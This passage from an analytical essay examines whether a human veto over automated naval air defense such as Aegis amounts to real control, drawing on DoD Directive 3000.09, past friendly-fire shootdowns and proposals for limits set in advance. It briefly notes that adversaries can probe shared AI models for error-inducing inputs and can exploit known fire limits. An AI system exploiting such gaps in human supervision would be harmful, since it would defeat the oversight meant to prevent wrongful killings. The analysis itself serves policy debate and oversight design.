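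The crew sets the conditions for automatic fire in advance, using rules known as doctrine statements. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) reports that a ship's doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the coming mission before each deployment. The board then prepares packages of semi-automated and fully automated behavior for the captain to activate.

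For example, a doctrine statement might let Aegis engage any track that comes within 20 km, flies below 100 meters, approaches faster than 250 meters per second and has not answered IFF. The sea-skimming missile in the earlier example would meet all four conditions, but so would a friendly jet with a broken transponder if it flew low and fast enough toward the ship.

In a strike group, both a ship's watch team and the admiral can therefore veto the ship's use of an automated weapon. The watch team can stop the weapon directly, but the admiral has to radio the ship, and someone on watch has to hear the order and act on it. So the admiral's veto works only if the watch team can still stop the weapon.

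As engagements get faster, the admiral also loses his veto before the watch team does. Suppose Aegis matches a track to a doctrine statement and launches a missile ten seconds later. The watch team has those ten seconds to stop the launch, but if a report takes ten seconds to reach the admiral, he doesn't hear about the engagement until the missile launches.

Even when there is time for both vetoes, the second may add little. If the watch team and the admiral each caught half of all mistakes independently, only a quarter would get past both. But if both are looking at the same misidentified track, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and nearly half could get through.

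The admiral has more influence over whether the ship uses automatic operation at all. For example, he could tell the captain not to use it while the carrier's jets are landing. The two shootdowns don't show how well a watch team supervises automatic fire, because in both cases a captain decided to shoot.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public text is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), from the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

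The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) quotes the full definition, which includes "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". An operator can override these systems but does not have to act before they fire. An Aegis ship in fully automated operation fits this description. The 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference.

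An operator-supervised weapon must have an override, but the definition sets no minimum time for using it. A weapon that gave its operator half a second to object would still count as supervised. The directive also requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and know how to switch its functions on and off. A weapon could meet all these requirements and still leave too little time to catch a mistake.

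Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend ships with people aboard. The exemption applies to defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning those that leave little time to respond or involve more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one.

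The exempted weapons may select and engage only "materiel targets" (equipment). The Department of Defense's 2012 edition of its directive similarly excluded "selecting humans as targets". Neither phrase clearly protects the crew of a jet or the passengers of an airliner, since the aircraft is equipment. The 2012 exemption covered only onboard defense of crewed ships. The 2023 edition added networked defense, which presumably lets a supervised weapon on one ship defend another.

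An exempt weapon must still pass testing and a legal review, and the military must record why the exemption applies. Commanders may not use the weapon for purposes outside the exemption without specific approval. A ship's automatic defense against missiles would normally be exempt, but an armed drone that hunted for targets ashore while an operator watched would not. The department therefore requires senior review for some weapons even when an operator has a veto.

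The exemption also relies on supervision when supervision is hardest. A time-critical attack leaves the operator less time to veto, and a saturation attack divides the operator's attention. Waiting in these conditions could lose the ship, which is a good reason to allow automatic fire and accept less human control, but it doesn't show that the operator still has control.

#### No human-in-the-loop rule

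US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. In April 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said he thought policy required a human in the decision to use lethal force against another person. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him, pointing out that the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons had no such rule. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made the same correction after the directive's 2023 revision.

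The misunderstanding persists partly because officials still use the phrase "in the loop". In June 2026 a Pentagon official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This may describe what the department does, but the directive does not require it. The statement leaves open whether shooting down one missile in a large attack counts as a "critical operational decision".

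The department made its statement in response to a report about new targeting doctrine, which it had approved in April but not announced. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a person starts an action, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. It also calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

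#### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Donald Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision schedule for the first time. The deadline fell in early September, but it is unclear from public reporting whether the department met it.

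NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how a relatively obscure policy became central to a Washington argument over whether the military had adequate safeguards. Part of that argument is about definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more limited update. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS instead proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

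That proposal would matter to a strike group, where one ship's radar may detect a target, a second ship's crew may identify it and a third ship may fire. If software connects these steps, a sailor who can stop only the last ship's missile does not supervise the whole weapon. He may catch a launch error but have no way to question the identification that led to the launch.

### The argument by analogy

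Command by negation would support human-on-the-loop control as follows:

1. An admiral who can veto a captain's actions is in control of them.
2. A person who can veto a machine's actions stands in the same relation to the machine.
3. That person is therefore in control of the machine.

The conclusion follows if "control" means the same thing throughout. But the word can mean either having authority over an action and responsibility for it, or being able to prevent the action when it is wrong.

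The Navy gives the admiral control in the sense of authority. He may overrule the captain, and the Navy can hold him responsible if he fails to. Devitt similarly distinguishes command from control, writing that command can ensure responsibility for a technology without constant direct control. By this standard, someone can be in command of a fast automatic weapon even if he cannot stop each shot.

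The evidence that the admiral can prevent a wrong shot is much weaker. In 1988 Admiral Less had a chance to object but could not tell that the Vincennes had misidentified the airliner. In 2024 the Truman's staff had evidence of a mistake but did not give the order to stop. If the Navy's precedent establishes only that a supervisor has the authority to intervene, as both staffs did, it does not show that he will be able to stop a machine's mistakes.

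The admiral also has forms of control other than the veto. The Navy has trained the captain for years and chosen him for command. Before an attack, the admiral can explain his purpose, set the weapons control status and move ships or aircraft. If jamming cuts off the radio, he loses the veto but keeps much of this influence. Command by negation is therefore a precedent for adding a veto to other forms of control, not for relying on a veto alone.

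The president's 2026 memorandum defines "controllability" broadly, as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A sailor could meet this definition by switching off Aegis after it had shot down a friendly jet. That might save the next jet, but it is a weaker form of control than preventing the first shot.

The memorandum also makes it difficult to treat a machine as another subordinate, because it defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals* through whom authority passes. That chain includes the captain but not the weapon he activates. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators, so someone in the chain has to answer for what the machine does.

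### How a machine differs from a captain

A captain who learns that an incoming track is one of the carrier's own jets does not need a separate rule telling him to hold fire, because he knows why he is defending the carrier. Aegis applies the conditions its crew has activated. If nobody has given it a way to recognize a jet with a broken transponder, it cannot make up for that by reasoning from the admiral's purpose, because it does not understand that purpose.

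More capable AI may interpret purposes better than a fixed rule can, but an admiral would still need evidence that it did so reliably in combat. Feldman and colleagues warn that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that an exercise among friendly ships may look like war. A captain can ask what is going on, and a machine needs some equivalent, such as handing the decision to the crew when it cannot classify a track.

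Captains can also doubt their own conclusions. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because his crew had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. A machine will hold fire like this only if someone has designed it to do so when certain evidence is missing or contradictory.

Feldman and colleagues want military AI designed to indicate when its confidence is low. This would help a supervisor choose where to look, but only if the confidence figures were accurate. A system that confidently misidentified friendly aircraft would direct the supervisor's attention away from the mistakes he most needed to catch.

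A captain can answer questions about his reasons, as Rogers could have if Less had asked. A machine could display its data faster than a person could read it out, but seeing the inputs does not always explain the result. Feldman and colleagues doubt that intelligent machines will ever truly be able to explain their actions. They ask for a more modest ability to trace a behavior to the sources the system learned it from. Such a trace would help an investigator the next day more than a sailor who has ten seconds to decide.

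A captain and a machine also differ in responsibility. After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy investigated Hodges' judgment and paid engineers to correct Aegis. A captain knows beforehand that he may have to defend his decision and could lose his career over it, which gives him a reason to be careful. A machine has no such reason, so responsibility has to rest with the people who design, approve and use it.

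Human-on-the-loop control can be unfair to the supervisor. On the account Devitt uses, a person is morally responsible for a decision only if he was capable of making it, had the necessary knowledge and could reasonably foresee the consequences. A sailor who watches a weapon fire in half a second may meet none of these conditions. Naming him as the supervisor does not make him responsible in that sense, and it may draw attention away from the people who chose the weapon's settings.

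#### Speed and trust

A machine can act faster than its supervisor can understand its actions. Feldman and colleagues expect military competition to make this worse. If automation works, commanders will want more of it, and people will move from making decisions to supervising and finally to acting as a "killswitch operator" for a weapon that is always on. They think only a treaty could prevent this. Their prediction may be too strong, since a navy can restrict automation where delay does little harm. But it is plausible that air defense faces this pressure, because a faster missile leaves no time for steps that used to be safe.

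Repeated success also makes people trust a system more and check it less. Feldman and colleagues cite the Patriot, an American air-defense missile system involved in attacks on friendly forces in Iraq. They describe trust in the system as a contributing factor, and advise designers to assume that once people hand over any part of a task, they will hand over all of it.

This is also a problem with human subordinates, as it was with Less and Rogers. But a captain can lose his admiral's trust without affecting confidence in other captains, whereas a failure in shared software gives commanders reason to doubt every system that uses it.

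#### One error on many ships

Suppose ten captains see a similar situation and each has a 1% chance of firing at a friendly aircraft. If their errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will fire, but almost no chance that all ten will. If the ten ships instead use identical software that fails in 1% of such situations, there is a 1% chance that every ship will fire.

The expected number of mistakes is one-tenth in both cases. The software makes mistakes on fewer occasions, but when it fails, it fails everywhere. This is worse for a force that could survive losing one aircraft but not ten.

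Shared software also makes it harder for one ship to correct another. In 1988 the crew of the Sides could see that the Iranian aircraft was climbing while the crew of the Vincennes reported a descent. If both crews had depended on the same faulty software, both might have missed the discrepancy. The Gettysburg investigation showed that this concern is realistic, because the Navy later found the cruiser's IFF fault across the surface fleet.

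Feldman and colleagues call such uniformity a predictable single point of failure and recommend developing several different models for the same task. They also warn that an enemy who obtains a widely available AI model can search for inputs that cause it to make mistakes. Human Rights Watch notes that the directive includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of failure. Using different software on different ships would reduce the risk of them all making the same error, though the Navy would have more programs to test and maintain.

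Human errors are also partly correlated. Captains attend the same schools, read the same intelligence and follow the same rules. Before both shootdowns, crews expected an attack, which made an unidentified aircraft look more threatening. The ten-captain example therefore exaggerates the difference between people and software, although people are still likely to vary more than identical copies of a program.

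### Where machines have an advantage

People on watch can get tired, become less careful late at night, mishear an altitude, or hold back a correction that would embarrass a senior officer. Machines do not have these weaknesses, which is a large advantage in air defense, where a watch team may wait for hours and then have to respond within seconds.

The Vincennes case partly supports automation. The ship's computers recorded that Flight 655 was climbing while a petty officer called out a falling altitude. A machine following the sample doctrine statement given earlier would have avoided the trained crew's error, because it could fire only at targets below 100 meters and the airliner was at almost 4,000 meters when the first missile left the ship.

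But a doctrine statement covering any aircraft that came from a military airfield and ignored warnings might have allowed the shot at Flight 655. Admiral Crowe thought those criteria might have justified shooting even without the F-14 identification. Automation would have helped only if the people writing its conditions had chosen better ones than the people on watch used.

Limits can control a machine more firmly than an order controls a person. When Lee told Ewell to take a hill if "practicable", Ewell had to decide what the word meant. A working system does not have to interpret a maximum range of 20 km, and it will not exceed that range to exploit an opportunity. An admiral can therefore know more about what the system will not do than about what a captain with the same weapons will not do.

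This advantage depends on correct data and software. A range limit will not work if the system has the wrong range, and an IFF condition may be dangerous if the receiver misses replies. Limits also work best for things a ship can measure, such as height, speed and distance. "Do not fire at anyone who is not attacking" better states what the admiral wants, but is much harder to turn into a reliable condition.

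### Veto, approval or limits

The argument that a veto is enough is strongest for missile defense, where the ship is protecting its crew, the targets are usually machines and waiting may be very dangerous. The directive's exemption reflects this case. The April 2026 targeting doctrine is broader and anticipates AI systems that start many kinds of actions while people monitor them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts human supervision only under stricter conditions. According to Devitt, it wants supervision to be effective, with people able to intervene and deactivate a weapon in time. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that select people as targets. A veto that comes too late would not meet the first requirement. A ship's automatic defense could meet that requirement against slow targets but not fast ones, even with the same crew and controls.

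Others want a person to approve each attack. Murray's principle applies to lethal effects on another human, so it would not necessarily require approval for a shot at an unmanned missile. But a rule that requires approval only for crewed targets depends on identifying the target correctly, and the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg both misidentified their targets.

In 2012, Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom Devitt quotes, set a more demanding standard, which a quick tap on an approval button would not meet. He argued that the person who verifies a target and starts the attack must have enough time to deliberate, as well as suitable training and information.

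Requiring an officer to approve each shot is more practical in ship defense than critics sometimes suggest. In the earlier sea-skimmer example, the ship has 42 seconds between identifying the missile and its last useful launch, which is normally enough for an officer on the same ship to approve one shot. But he would have only about five seconds per missile if eight arrived together, and no time against a missile three times as fast.

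US diplomats have also argued that approval can be a poor measure of control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes their statement that an operator may approve every recommended strike by "reflexively pressing a button", which would give him control of each launch but involve little judgment. The diplomats added that automation can itself put human judgment into practice. They are right about hurried approvals, but a hurried veto has the same weakness, and an operator who does nothing exercises even less judgment.

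#### Control by limits set beforehand

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine so that people can trust its performance. The directive uses both. Designers must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or get more input from an operator.

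The limit on area was new in 2023. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, concluded that the department could no longer field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". Such limits give commanders a form of control that does not depend on noticing an error in the last few seconds. An automatic weapon that can fire for only ten minutes and only within 20 km of a ship can do less damage than one without those limits, even if nobody is watching it.

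Devitt has developed this idea into an "advance control directive", modeled on the medical documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Before deployment, commanders would work with the autonomous system in simulations, exercises and trials. They would then authorize certain future actions and record who was responsible for them.

Simulations would let people examine decisions at a speed they could follow. Engineers could slow down a missile engagement so that officers could question each step, or speed up the uneventful weeks of an undersea patrol. For a swarm, they could run many versions of the same mission and show officers the range of results. Devitt presents this as a philosophical proposal and does not specify legal requirements or operational limits for any particular weapon.

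An Aegis doctrine review board already does a version of this when it prepares packages before a deployment, but these packages can become outdated. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders reassigned strike aircraft to air defense at short notice. A package written weeks earlier could not have accounted for where those jets would be. The captain or the admiral would have had to recognize that the old limits no longer fit.

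An enemy may also learn the limits set for automatic fire. If Aegis fires automatically only at targets below 100 meters, an attacker can fly at 150 meters and force the crew to respond manually. Wider limits would cover that attacker but also more friendly and civilian aircraft. Commanders have to choose between these risks before they know exactly what the next target will be.

Even so, limits set in advance have a firmer basis in naval practice than the analogy with a veto. An admiral already controls air defense by setting the weapons control status, assigning airspace and telling ships which threats they may engage. These measures work even when a missile arrives too quickly for him to intervene. A machine operating under such limits should still have a person who can stop it and change the settings, because someone may notice a problem that the planners missed.

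### Supervising uncrewed vessels and aircraft

The 2023 directive made a form of command by negation possible for uncrewed craft. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against equipment. The Navy could, for example, put a gun on an uncrewed vessel and let it shoot at incoming drones unless a remote operator objected. The policy permits this but is not a naval plan to supervise a fleet that way.

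The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change had made it easier to develop "Spot the lethal robot", an armed four-legged robot. The same exemption covers very different weapons. A gun on a patrol vessel in the open ocean poses less danger to bystanders than one on a vehicle in a busy port, even if both are used defensively against equipment.

Uncrewed vessels lack one of the two vetoes that exist on an Aegis ship, because nobody aboard can stop the weapon. Stopping it depends on a remote operator and a communications link. If the enemy jams the link, nobody is supervising the vessel. A human captain cut off in the same way would keep his delegated authority and use his judgment.

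The Department of Defense's 2012 edition was more cautious about semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If communications failed, these weapons were not to select targets that an authorized person had not already chosen. This is the opposite of the rule for naval officers, who may continue to act when they hear nothing. The cautious rule makes sense for an uncrewed vessel because a wrong shot may kill people, while holding fire risks only the vessel and its equipment, unless the vessel is also defending a crewed ship.

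The Navy could require different degrees of supervision for different jobs on the same vessel. Firlej and Taeihagh separate a weapon system's mobility and navigation from its targeting and trigger. An operator might let the vessel steer itself and intervene only when necessary, but have to approve any shot. Devitt describes a similar approach to navigation on the Australian Bluebottle surveillance vessel, which travels autonomously and switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, such as to avoid a collision.

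The military is preparing to use many more uncrewed systems. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to plan a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own budget and career fields. If such a command sends armed vessels to work with a carrier strike group, the Navy will have to decide how many vessels one operator may supervise, and whether that operator or the group's admiral makes the final decision on whether they fire.
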